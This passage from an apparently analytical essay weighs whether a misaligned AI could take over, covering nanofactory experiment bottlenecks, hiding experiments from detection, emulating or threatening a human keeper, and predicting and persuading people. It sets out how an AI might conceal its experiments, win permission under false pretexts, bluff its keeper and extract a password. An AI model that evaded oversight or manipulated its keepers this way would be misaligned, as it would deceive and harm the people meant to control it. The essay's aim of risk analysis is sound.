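*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* argues mainly from the lack of well-studied parts. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because manufacturers have studied every chip on it and can say exactly how it will behave. Nobody has studied parts for nanomachines in this way, so an AI would need first-rate laboratories to make the parts, build prototypes and report in detail how they failed. The essay argues that without such reports, even 10,000 simultaneous attempts would probably not be enough.

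One reader compared this to someone in the sixteenth century insisting that nobody will ever know what the sun is made of, because nobody can go there to take a sample. Astronomers later worked it out from the sun's light, but they could interpret that light only because chemists had heated known elements in laboratories and recorded the colours each one gave off. So measurements are still necessary, even though they can turn out to be far easier than anyone expected.

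A complicated machine doesn't necessarily take a huge number of experiments. If it uses ten kinds of standard part, testing each kind alone and then next to every kind, including its own, takes 65 tests. Two identical parts need a test because they might stick together, as the diamond-building tools did in the calculations. Designers could then treat the parts a bit more like chips on a circuit board. But parts that behave well in pairs may still fail in larger groups, and there are another 120 combinations of three different kinds.

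*Contra EY* estimates the delay from the history of technology. It accepts that projects can go quickly when they build on decades of earlier work. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna made the first batch of its COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. Progress was much slower when inventors had little to build on. It took 27 years to get from the Wright brothers' first efforts to mass-produced aircraft, 36 years from the first synthetic mRNA to a mass-produced mRNA vaccine, and 63 years from an early submarine to one that could sink a warship. *Contra EY* concludes that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people for its supplies.

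These figures are a poor guide to how long the experiments themselves take. As a commenter pointed out, they include long periods when few people were working on the problem, or when other necessary technology didn't exist. *Contra EY* counts 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb, but physicists discovered nuclear fission only at the end of 1938, less than seven years before the bomb. Moderna's 45 days, by contrast, leave out the clinical trials that followed, which took most of 2020.

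Titotal expects experiments to slow an AI down and expose it to mistakes and discovery. If the AI could calculate its whole plan, it might carry it out in days or weeks. If it has to experiment and the first batch of proteins fails, it may have to buy a building, hire people to find out what went wrong, and invent a reason for the work. It will also make mistakes, some of which it can't undo. For example, some of its weapons might react with something in the atmosphere and go off early, which would warn everyone. Each experiment also gives people another chance to notice the plan.

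### How much a faster mind helps

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that minds thinking a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily invent things a thousand times faster. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online material for their book, they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse shortens the trip to 72 minutes, making it only 2.5 times as fast. No vehicle could make the trip more than three times as fast, because the shopping itself still takes an hour.

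But they think a clever enough mind could shorten the hour in the shop too. It could run many tests at once, or combine several in one experiment and separate the results by thinking harder. It could also look for quicker tests, build faster instruments, or skip a test by designing a device that would work whichever of its ten best guesses was right.

How much time this saves depends on whether each experiment has to wait for the one before. Suppose a design needs 100 rounds of trials, each taking two weeks. Run one after another, they take 200 weeks, or nearly four years. Ten laboratories could share the rounds and finish in 20 weeks if the rounds are independent, but they would be no faster than one laboratory if each round depends on the result of the last. Yudkowsky's plan has some of this dependence, since the first nanofactory has to build the second before anyone can test what the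 second makes.

An AI could save some time by preparing for every possible result. If each round has ten possible outcomes, the AI could do two rounds at once by running the first experiment together with the ten that might follow it, then ignoring the nine that turn out not to matter. That takes 11 experiments. Doing three rounds at once takes 111, and would shorten the project from 200 weeks to 68. But six rounds at once would take 111,111 experiments, so the AI would avoid exponential growth in computing only by accepting it in laboratory work.

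Faster instruments could help more. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that the AI could direct it without waiting for people to follow instructions. Titotal notes that a nanofactory would also speed up experiments, but that this is no use to someone trying to build the first one. The instrument could be much simpler than a nanofactory, though. If the AI spent ten two-week rounds developing an instrument that cut every later round to a day, it could then finish the 100 rounds eight months after starting. If the instrument took 80 rounds to develop, it would save only about half a year.

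Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which researchers expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. They mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment, and finished $300 million under budget. This shows that people can greatly speed up a slow step. But getting those better methods took more than a decade, so the project finished only two years, or 13 per cent, sooner than planned.

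Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that people experiment less when experiments are expensive. Software engineers try things constantly and fix whatever breaks, while the builders of a space probe try hard to get it right before launch. But those builders can avoid experimenting in space because they have done so much testing on the ground, where they put the probe's parts through vacuum chambers and vibration tests.

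The best example of reasoning taking the place of experiment is Einstein's general theory of relativity. It explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't, so careful physicists had good reason to believe it before astronomers tested it during the eclipse of 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares say that test came eight years after the theory. This is true only if we count from 1911, when Einstein predicted only half the correct bending of starlight by the sun. He corrected the prediction in 1915 without seeing an eclipse, which supports their point. But astronomers had already measured Mercury's orbit very precisely, and nobody has made similar measurements for the parts of a nanofactory. Titotal notes that an AI would start with every published experimental result, but he doubts that this would be enough.

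### What AI-run laboratories have done

AI systems have recently begun to plan laboratory experiments and learn from the results. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) claims that iteration (trying something, measuring it and trying again) is the bottleneck in much of life science, and that automated laboratories can remove that bottleneck.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and asked it to find a cheaper way of making a protein outside living cells. GPT-5 chose the recipes, which combined the contents of broken-up bacteria with DNA and a long list of chemicals. Robots mixed them in plates with 384 tiny wells, enough for 78 recipes in four copies each, and usually left them for 20 hours. The test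 protein glows green, so an instrument could measure how much each recipe had made, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round.

The laboratory tested 29,527 recipes in six rounds over six months. Testing them one at a time, at 20 hours each, would have taken 67 years. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698.

This supports what Yudkowsky and Soares say about running many tests at once, but it's less encouraging about the time between rounds. Six reactions of 20 hours add up to five days, so most of the six months went on other things, such as preparing materials, queueing for machines and fixing problems. Even the last three rounds, which were the fastest, took about 20 days each. A better-organised laboratory could presumably shorten the rounds a lot.

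The first round of measurements was also unreliable, because copies of the same recipe often varied by more than 40 per cent. Averaging four such copies leaves an uncertainty of about 20 per cent, which is too much to tell a slightly better recipe from a lucky one. The staff changed some of the solutions so that the robots could dispense them more precisely. This reduced the typical variation to 17 per cent and the uncertainty to 8.5 per cent. Without the change, they would have needed about 22 copies of every recipe to reach the same uncertainty.

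Only two of the 480 GPT-5 plate designs that reached the robots were badly wrong. In one, a unit conversion error left the wells with nothing but two sugars. A checking program had already rejected many faulty designs, and the researchers had generated twice as many as they needed to allow for this. In a laboratory, such a mistake wastes a plate. But if each step of a 100-step plan had the same one-in-240 chance of an error that nobody could repair, the plan would fail about a third of the time.

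People did more of the work than the word "autonomous" suggests. They wrote the robots' instructions, bought the extra ingredients GPT-5 specified, and improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. Before the fourth round, they also gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record. The results then improved sharply, but too much had changed at once to tell how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5.

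The task also suited this method unusually well. Chemists already had recipes that worked, and every mixture produced a number that showed whether GPT-5's recipes were improving. The first nanofactory, by contrast, might do nothing until several new parts worked together. Even the winning recipes didn't always work for similar tasks. When Smith and colleagues used one to make 12 other proteins, only six appeared in amounts visible on a standard test.

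The number of trials needed can vary greatly even between similar tasks. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that more than 20 per cent of the proteins its models designed stuck to their targets, but the rate for individual targets ranged from zero to 90 per cent. Where every design failed, nobody knows how many more would be needed to find one that works.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery that its AI model Claude had made much faster than people could follow it up in the laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude found the enzyme system with only high-level direction from scientists. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, about 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching a database for unusual versions of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They found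 more than 200,000 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20 candidates. One copy then noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats next to an enzyme's gene. The repeats look a bit like those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

Anthropic says such a search could take an experienced scientist weeks or months. But people did all the laboratory work, and Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reported in October that they still hadn't worked out what the system does.

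It is also unclear how original the discovery was. The enzyme was already known, though The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports Anthropic's view that Claude was apparently the first to recognise key features of the wider system. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished research describes "essentially the same finding". He also said his team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

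If Claude did benefit from Mestre's work, the discovery took far more than 21 hours of research. If it didn't, this is a good example of an answer that was already in the data and could be found with a thorough enough search. Either way, Claude could find the repeats by searching, but finding out what they do takes experiments.

The time between rounds matters because small differences add up over many rounds. This table shows how long 100 rounds would take if each could start only after the previous one finished. The time for chips is from *Contra EY*, which quotes an estimate of 14 to 24 weeks from raw materials to finished product.

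| What happens in each round | Length of a round | Time for 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Run a short program | 1 second | Under 2 minutes |
| Make a protein, with no other delays | 20 hours | 12 weeks |
| Make and test thousands of mixtures, at the pace of the last three rounds at Ginkgo | 20 days | 5.5 years |
| Manufacture a new computer chip | 14 to 24 weeks | 27 to 46 years |

Engineers don't need 100 rounds of experiments to design a chip, because they can simulate it accurately enough to find most mistakes before they build it. Experimenting takes longest where the AI's calculations are unreliable and its tests are slow.

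### Whether the experiments can stay hidden

One commenter on *Contra EY* thinks secrecy could slow an AI down a lot, but expects an AI with human help to do research considerably faster than people. So an AI that hides what it's doing may lose much of its speed advantage.

If each experiment independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing the plan, 100 experiments carry a risk of discovery of about 10 per cent. The AI that prepares for every outcome three rounds ahead finishes in 68 weeks instead of 200, but it runs about 3,700 experiments, which raises the risk to about 97 per cent. The chances are unlikely to be independent, however, because a laboratory that fills the first order without asking questions will probably fill the hundredth too.

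An AI might also hide its experiments inside useful work. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* replies that experiments on other things wouldn't teach the AI much about nanomachines. This argument is fairly convincing for diamond-building tools, which hardly anyone works on, but much less so for the protein stage of Yudkowsky's plan. Laboratories make and test new proteins every day, so an order for a few more wouldn't look strange.

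Automated laboratories could make hidden experiments easier to catch because they record everything they do, but somebody has to read and understand the records. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 could use only the ingredients and amounts on an approved list, and a person had to buy anything else. Even so, the researchers found the two bad plates only after the robots had run them, and those were mistakes that nobody was trying to hide.

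Titotal thinks that watching for AI experiments could be one of the most useful ways to prevent a catastrophe, especially if people can use other AIs to help. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* suggests keeping AI out of biotechnology laboratories for now and creating a worldwide warning system for the technologies a takeover would need. AI companies are instead bringing AI into biology. OpenAI has worked with Ginkgo, and Anthropic has built its own biology laboratory, although Business Today reports that people do all the laboratory work in that research programme and don't handle pathogens that can infect humans.

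Detecting the experiments may not help if the AI has permission to run them. *Contra EY* predicts that an AI would spend decades persuading people to let it run complex experiments and take over supply chains, supposedly to improve their lives. Everyone would know about the experiments but not their real purpose.

When an AI can't calculate something it needs to know, it may still be able to find out by experiment, but this takes time and people might notice. The delay and risk could be tiny for breaking into a company's computers, because the AI can try its ideas on its own copy of the program. A nanofactory could require years of work in other people's laboratories. The delay and risk would probably be greatest for the weapon in Yudkowsky's plan, because titotal expects the AI to need test runs that kill people, possibly a lot of them.

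## What it would cost to simulate a human brain

An AI trying to control a person could test sentences on an emulation of that person's brain. The computing power an emulation needs depends on what it is used for.

The usual estimates of the brain's computing power are for a machine as capable as a human brain, however it works inside, and for a model that behaves like a human being, though not like anyone in particular. They are a poor guide to the computing power needed to copy a particular person's brain and predict what that person will do. An AI that hopes to talk its way past Dave, the keeper in the thought experiment about simulated copies, would want such a copy of Dave's brain.

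In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set separate standards for emulating a generic human and a particular one. A generic emulation has to produce the full range of normal human behavior and learning. An individual emulation also has to keep most of one person's memories and skills, and its activity has to resemble that person's brain activity more than anyone else's. Meeting this standard still wouldn't be enough for the AI, because a copy could resemble Dave more than anyone else does and still give a different answer than he would when asked to open the box.

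### Counting the operations

Neurons send brief electrical pulses to one another across junctions called synapses. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. The simplest estimates multiply the number of synapses by the number of operations each one needs per second. The inventor Ray Kurzweil assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection, which comes to 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. AI Impacts finds that estimates of this general kind run from 10^12 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The lowest figure it lists is 10^11, from the mathematician John von Neumann in 1958, or about one operation per second for every neuron.

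The estimates get much larger as the model includes more biology. Sandberg and Bostrom work through several levels of detail:

- A model of the signals between neurons updates 10^15 connections a thousand times a second, with 10 operations each time. That makes 10^19 FLOP/s, although their table gives 10^18.
- A model of the electricity inside each neuron divides the cell into thousands of small compartments and calculates the voltages and currents in each one, which takes about 10^22 FLOP/s.
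- Keeping track of a hundred or so chemicals in every compartment raises this to 10^25.
- A model of individual molecules has to move 10^25 of them forward every femtosecond, at a thousand operations per molecule, which takes 10^43.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked only how much would be enough to perform the brain's tasks. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. One counts the brain's mechanisms, as above, and another scales up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, such as the retina. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is less than 10 per cent. He stresses that these figures aren't minimums, since the brain's way of doing a task may not be the most efficient.

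The following table applies these figures to a cluster that performs 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, the speed of the leading AI supercomputer of early 2025.

| What the model has to reproduce | FLOP/s per brain | What the cluster could run |
|---|---|---|
| The brain's abilities, by any method | 10^15 | 200,000 brains in real time |
| Signals between neurons | 10^18 | 200 brains in real time |
| Voltages and currents inside neurons | 10^22 | One brain, 50 times too slowly |
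| Chemicals inside neurons | 10^25 | One brain, 50,000 times too slowly |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 | One second of one brain in about 10^15 years |

The machine that Pilz and colleagues project for 2030 would be a hundred times faster, so it could run the electrical model, in the middle of this table, at twice the speed of a real brain. It would still need more than ten trillion years to run one second of the molecular model, at the bottom.

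### How much detail matters

Whole brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means there is a level below which the details average out and a model can ignore them. Old games consoles have such a level. A program can imitate a console by copying what the console does with its bits and ignoring the currents in its chips, because small changes in the currents don't affect the bits. Turbulent fluids have no such level, and if brains don't either, whole brain emulation isn't feasible.

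Most participants at the Oxford workshop thought that a model of the brain would have to include at least the signals between neurons and at most the chemicals inside them, which would require 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. AI Impacts describes this as a poll of neuroscientists, but the participants also included the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Toby Ord, and Freitas and Merkle of the Nanofactory Collaboration. The poll was small and informal, so it's weak evidence.

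The brain's energy use gives a better reason to doubt that anyone needs the molecular model. By Landauer's principle, a result from thermodynamics, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith doesn't consider this kind of argument airtight, but he thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more FLOP/s than such limits suggest. The molecular model exceeds the limit by a factor of more than 10^21, so nearly all of its computation would probably go to simulating molecular motion that the brain doesn't use to think.

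Molecular models can still be useful on a small scale. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) expect researchers to use them to study single ion channels, the gates that let charged atoms into a neuron, and then put the results into simpler models. Even this is hard, because typical molecular simulations cover at most a few millionths of a second, and the channels often take thousands of times longer to open.

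### Memory and waiting

Peak FLOP/s figures leave out memory and communication. A simulation has to repeatedly read the strength of every synapse from memory and pass signals between chips, and chips do no useful work while they wait for data.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that modeling the signals between a brain's neurons takes 8,000 terabytes of memory. The cluster in the table has 200,000 chips, most of them with 80 gigabytes each, so it has enough memory for two or three such models, though it is fast enough to run 200. Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths in his simulation, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

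The later web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a human-sized model would need about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes, and says the main hardware bottlenecks are now memory and the links between chips. None of these figures is very firm, because even for a mouse brain, one edition gives about 10^14 FLOP/s and the other gives 5 to 10 × 10^15.

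Two teams have run networks of roughly human size. One simulated a human-scale cerebellum, the part of the brain that fine-tunes movement, with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. It ran on Japan's K supercomputer, 578 times more slowly than real time. At full speed, K could have done about 1.2 million operations per synapse for each simulated second, compared with the 10,000 that Sandberg and Bostrom's formula allows. Some of the extra capacity was used to simulate the neurons themselves, but much of it was probably lost while processors waited.

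The other team, led by Lu, simulated a whole brain with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired, and had only about a twentieth of the synapses that Sandberg and Bostrom assume.

Zanichelli and colleagues class such runs as feasibility studies. Lu's team had no map of individual connections, so they used brain scans that average over cubes 3 millimetres wide, then adjusted the model until its simulated blood-oxygen signals resembled a volunteer's. The match was fairly good, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. But each cube contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a model can match their average even if it gets nearly every individual neuron wrong. An AI with a large cluster could perhaps run a network this size in real time, but it wouldn't know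 which neurons to connect.

### The worm and the fly

Computing power is not the main obstacle to emulating the worm *C. elegans*. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. A detailed model of a neuron's electricity takes roughly a thousand operations per millisecond, so the whole worm needs about 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s, thousands of times less than a modern phone can do. But in 2020 Carlsmith wrote that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one in a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to build one, told him that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does.

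Zanichelli and colleagues report that models with simulated bodies now reproduce some of the worm's basic behaviors. But experimenters have recorded only about half of its neurons at once, and a wiring map leaves out much of what a modeller needs. An electron microscope shows which neurons touch, but very little about which chemicals they use or which ion channels they have. Hundreds of other signalling molecules can also drift between neurons that aren't connected. Different settings of a model can produce the same activity, so researchers often can't find the right ones just by watching a brain. They have to switch individual neurons on and off and see what happens.

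AI Impacts attributes the absence of a convincing worm emulation partly to a lack of funding. This is plausible because very few people work on brain emulation, but money would mostly buy better measurements. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) calls experimental data the main barrier, rather than hardware or algorithms. It also says that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less per project.

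Researchers mapped a fruit fly's brain in 2024, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Fly Has Been Uploaded* (2026). A company called Eon Systems later released a video of a virtual fly that walks around a sandpit, looks for pieces of banana and grooms itself, next to a display of its simulated brain. In March 2026 the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly", according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*.

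Eon had published no scientific paper. Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy", but The Verge's reporter, who had studied animal behavior, couldn't work out what the figure meant, and the experts The Verge interviewed wanted more evidence than Eon's blog post gave. Two weeks later, The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* described an experiment in which researchers used a neural network based on a worm's wiring to control a virtual fly's body. If such a network can make the virtual fly walk, then walking is poor evidence that a simulated brain works like a fly's.

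Other fly models have passed better tests. Zanichelli and colleagues, one of whom owns shares in Eon, say that models built from the wiring map have predicted how neurons respond during feeding and grooming. These results cover a few circuits in a typical fly. Predicting what one particular fly will do next is much harder, and is closer to the predictions an AI would need to make about Dave.

### Measuring one person

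The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and its images take up 1.4 million gigabytes. Software found about 16,000 cells in them, but the first release included only 104 that experts had corrected. Correcting the software's mistakes took more than three and a half hours per neuron. At that pace, one person working full time would need about 150 million years to correct a map of a whole brain.

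AI should greatly reduce the cost of mapping a brain. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a 2023 study for the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that mapping a mouse's brain would take $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. Checking is by far the most expensive part, and better software can do it. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The 2025 summary suggests the cost could fall to a dollar per neuron by around 2030, which would bring the total to $86 billion.

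Scanning a brain takes physical equipment, however good the software is. At current speeds, imaging one human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. The brain must also be dead, because technicians have to preserve it with chemicals and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick.

Measurements of a living brain are much cruder. During surgery, researchers have recorded up to about 100 human neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. An MRI scanner can image the whole brain from outside, but it measures blood flow, which responds so slowly that more than 20 spoken words can influence a single scan. Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every neuron in a living human brain will probably remain impossible.

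They suggest a way round this: learn from small animals how a neuron's structure determines its behavior, then apply the same rules to a map of a human brain. There is some evidence that this could work, since the size of a synapse in a mouse's cortex is a good guide to its strength. An AI might be very good at finding such rules, as AlphaFold was for protein shapes. But AlphaFold had the Protein Data Bank to learn from, while brain researchers very rarely have both a wiring map and activity recordings from the same animal. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away. A superintelligence could shorten that, but someone would still have to measure the brain, which an AI confined to a text terminal can't do itself.

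### Chaos in the brain

Even if the AI had a perfect map of Dave's brain, AI Impacts argues that the most accurate copy physics allows would stop matching anything chaotic in the original within about a second. Neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, typically with a Lyapunov time of less than a second. (The Lyapunov time is how long a tiny difference takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.)

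That somewhat understates how long a copy could last. Errors that start out a million times too small to change what the copy does need about 14 Lyapunov times to grow large enough, because 2.7^14 is roughly a million. That is seven seconds if the Lyapunov time is half a second. But no real scan would be nearly so accurate, and even seven seconds is too short for a conversation.

The brain is probably not chaotic throughout. People can remember their names for eighty years, which they couldn't do if every small disturbance spread to everything else in the brain. AI Impacts accepts that some behavior is predictable, because the relevant parts of the brain may not be behaving chaotically at the time. Chaos should matter most when a decision could easily go either way. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron could influence an animal's decision about what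 it had sensed.

An emulation doesn't have to follow the original exactly to be useful. By Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, it succeeds if it behaves as the original might have with slightly different noise in its neurons. Even the same person, living through the same five minutes twice, might act differently the second time.

So the AI could run its copy a thousand times, with small random differences, and count how often each sentence persuades it to open the box. Weather forecasters use the same method, running dozens of forecasts from slightly different starting points. At 10^18 FLOP/s per brain, a thousand five-minute conversations would take the cluster in the table 25 minutes, if memory weren't a problem. At 10^22 they would take almost six months. The AI would learn that a sentence works on, say, 60 per cent of the copies. That would be useful, but the AI gets only one attempt with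 the real Dave, and a 40 per cent chance of failure is high when a single refusal would end the plan.

Even the percentages could be wrong, since the statistics of chaotic systems aren't always stable. Heninger and Johnson point out that some systems settle into one of several different patterns depending on how they start. Moods may work like this. If the real Dave becomes suspicious over lunch and most of the copies don't, the AI's figures will be much too optimistic. The AI could correct them by watching him, though it couldn't learn much about his mood through a text terminal.

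Heninger and Johnson also think that chaos could make emulation itself require far more computing. If a single neuron amplifies tiny disturbances, a simple model of it may not be good enough, and the modeller would have to simulate its proteins. If the proteins also amplify disturbances, the modeller would have to simulate atoms. This would push the computing required towards the figures at the bottom of the table. But the extra detail is necessary only if the exact disturbances matter. Where their statistics are stable, a modeller could replace them with random numbers of the right size, which take very little computing. Nobody yet knows how much of the brain allows this. Fly emulations might provide the first real test, because researchers could check whether a simple model with added noise behaves as variably as real flies do.

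AI Impacts adds that beyond the first second or so, rules of thumb about how people behave may predict Dave better than a detailed simulation of his brain would. If so, an AI trying to manipulate him would do better to study his behavior than to simulate his brain.

### The threat to make copies

The AI that threatens Dave with millions of tortured copies only needs him to believe that he might be one of them. It doesn't need to predict his behavior, so chaos is a weak objection to this threat. Even if the copies all diverged from Dave and from one another within seconds of starting, each would still wonder whether it was the original.

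Limited computing power is a better objection. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, near the optimistic end of the estimates, the cluster would need 25 minutes to run a million copies through the five minutes before the threat. At 10^18 it would need 17 days, and at 10^22 about 475 years. Carrying out the threat would take far longer, because a billion years of simulated experience would occupy the cluster for 5,000 years at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, and for 50 years at 10^13, the lowest figure Carlsmith finds plausible. These times ignore memory limits.

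The AI has no scan of Dave's brain either, and with present methods it could get a detailed one only after his death, too late to threaten him. Text alone is a poor substitute for a scan. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary didn't mention, it would probably make one up.

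This is less reassuring for Dave than it seems, because a copy with invented memories wouldn't know they were invented. The AI could take an emulation of some other person, give it memories of a plausible childhood and a job guarding an AI, and call it Dave. That emulation would also remember being Dave, and might also object that nobody had ever scanned its brain. Its beliefs about the speed of computers could be invented too. The AI would need only a generic human emulation that it can edit, but somebody would first have to build one from a scan of at least one human brain, which nobody has managed to do.

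But the AI could also bluff. Criminals sometimes phone people, claim to have kidnapped a relative who is actually safe, and collect a ransom because the listener is frightened enough to pay. The figures above would help Dave only if he knew and trusted them while the AI was talking to him.

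## Predicting and persuading people without simulating them

People predict and persuade one another every day without knowing anything about each other's neurons. If an AI can do the same with Dave, the enormous computing power needed to emulate his brain won't protect him. Whether it can depends on how much the AI can learn about him from his words, and on how much it has to know before it speaks.

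### Guessing a password from a week of chat

Titotal illustrates how little a conversation can reveal with the example of an AI that must guess an employee's password after a week of chat. The password has at most ten characters, and the AI has about a month of computing time before its single guess.

Titotal puts the number of possible passwords at about 10^14, which is correct for ten lower-case letters. He means to include digits as well, which raises the number to about 4 × 10^15. The AI can do far better than guess at random, because people prefer passwords they can remember. It could start from leaked lists of real passwords and adjust the odds as it learns about the employee. For example, if the employee is a native English speaker, passwords with English words become more likely and passwords with Polish words less likely.

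Most of what he writes is much harder to use. Suppose the AI makes an odd remark and he replies that it sounds creepy. To learn anything about the password from this, the AI must estimate how the chance of that reply depends on which password he chose. Titotal says this turns a problem about passwords into one about brains, and imagines a greatly simplified brain of 100 billion neurons, each either on or off. Even if the AI knew the state of all but 1 per cent of the neurons, there would be 2^1,000,000,000 possible brains, a number with about 300 million digits. The reply also depends on what else has happened to the employee, such as whether his boss shouted at him or a car alarm woke him in the night.

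The 300 million digits are the weaker part of this argument because, as with the travelling salesman's routes, the number of possibilities is a poor guide to how hard it is to find a useful answer. Many of those brains would behave alike, so the AI could group them together, much as people group others by temperament when they call someone grumpy. Titotal accepts that rough models of people can work. He expects an AI to infer the employee's native language, age, gender, race and level of education from a week of chat, but thinks it would learn less and less after that.

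His last version of the example is harder to answer. The AI learns from a note that the password is the name of the employee's first cat. The employee's parents got the cat from someone they met once, twenty years ago, so the AI would have to work out how a stranger named cats. The chat log contains no evidence about this, and more computing power wouldn't help.

But the AI is part of the conversation, so it could ask him about his pets, and many people would answer. One friendly question may get the AI a fact that no calculation could provide, and the AI then has to persuade rather than predict.

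One reader of the essay had tried to guess other people's passwords about ten times and got two right at the first attempt. The reader admits that selection effects weaken this evidence, since people presumably rarely try unless they already have a good guess in mind. The reader also asks whether at least one important password somewhere might be predictable. An AI with a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing each of a thousand people's passwords would have a 63 per cent chance of guessing at least one. That would help an AI that can choose among many locks, but the AI in titotal's example faces a single lock and a single employee.

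### Predicting choices and opinions

Researchers have now tested how well language models predict people from words alone. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, took Llama, a language model that Meta had released, and trained it further on more than 10 million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The extra training took about five days on one graphics chip. They kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. On average, Centaur gave the option that a person actually chose a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for psychologists' specialised models and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. (These are geometric averages, converted from the published scores.)

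Centaur also did better than the other models when Binz and colleagues changed the story around a task or added another option. But in the main test, Centaur was given each person's earlier choices in the same experiment, and most of the experiments are small games with a few possible moves. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises doubts about treating Centaur as a theory of how the mind works. A manipulator might not care why a prediction is right, but the doubt matters more in situations unlike any in the training data, such as an AI asking its keeper to let it out.

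Models can also predict the behaviour of groups well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop and correctly predicts the direction of differences between groups 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics.

A model can accurately predict the distribution of a group's answers and still be useless for predicting any one member's. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain this with a thought experiment in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* Randomly shuffling a model's predicted answers among a thousand people leaves the average and spread unchanged but removes all information about who gave which answer. An election campaign could still use the shuffled predictions to gauge overall opinion, but not to predict how a particular voter would answer.

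The most encouraging results for predicting individuals come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, then asked a language model to answer survey questions as each person would. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, which shows how consistent their own answers are. The table gives the results from the revised version of the study, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

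| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

The original version became known for an accuracy of 85 per cent, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this meant 85 per cent of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers. On the same scale, the best simulation in the table scores 92 per cent, and giving everyone the most common answer scores 75. The interview and surveys therefore took the model two-thirds of the way from the most common answer's score to the 100 per cent that represents people's own consistency, which is a more informative measure.

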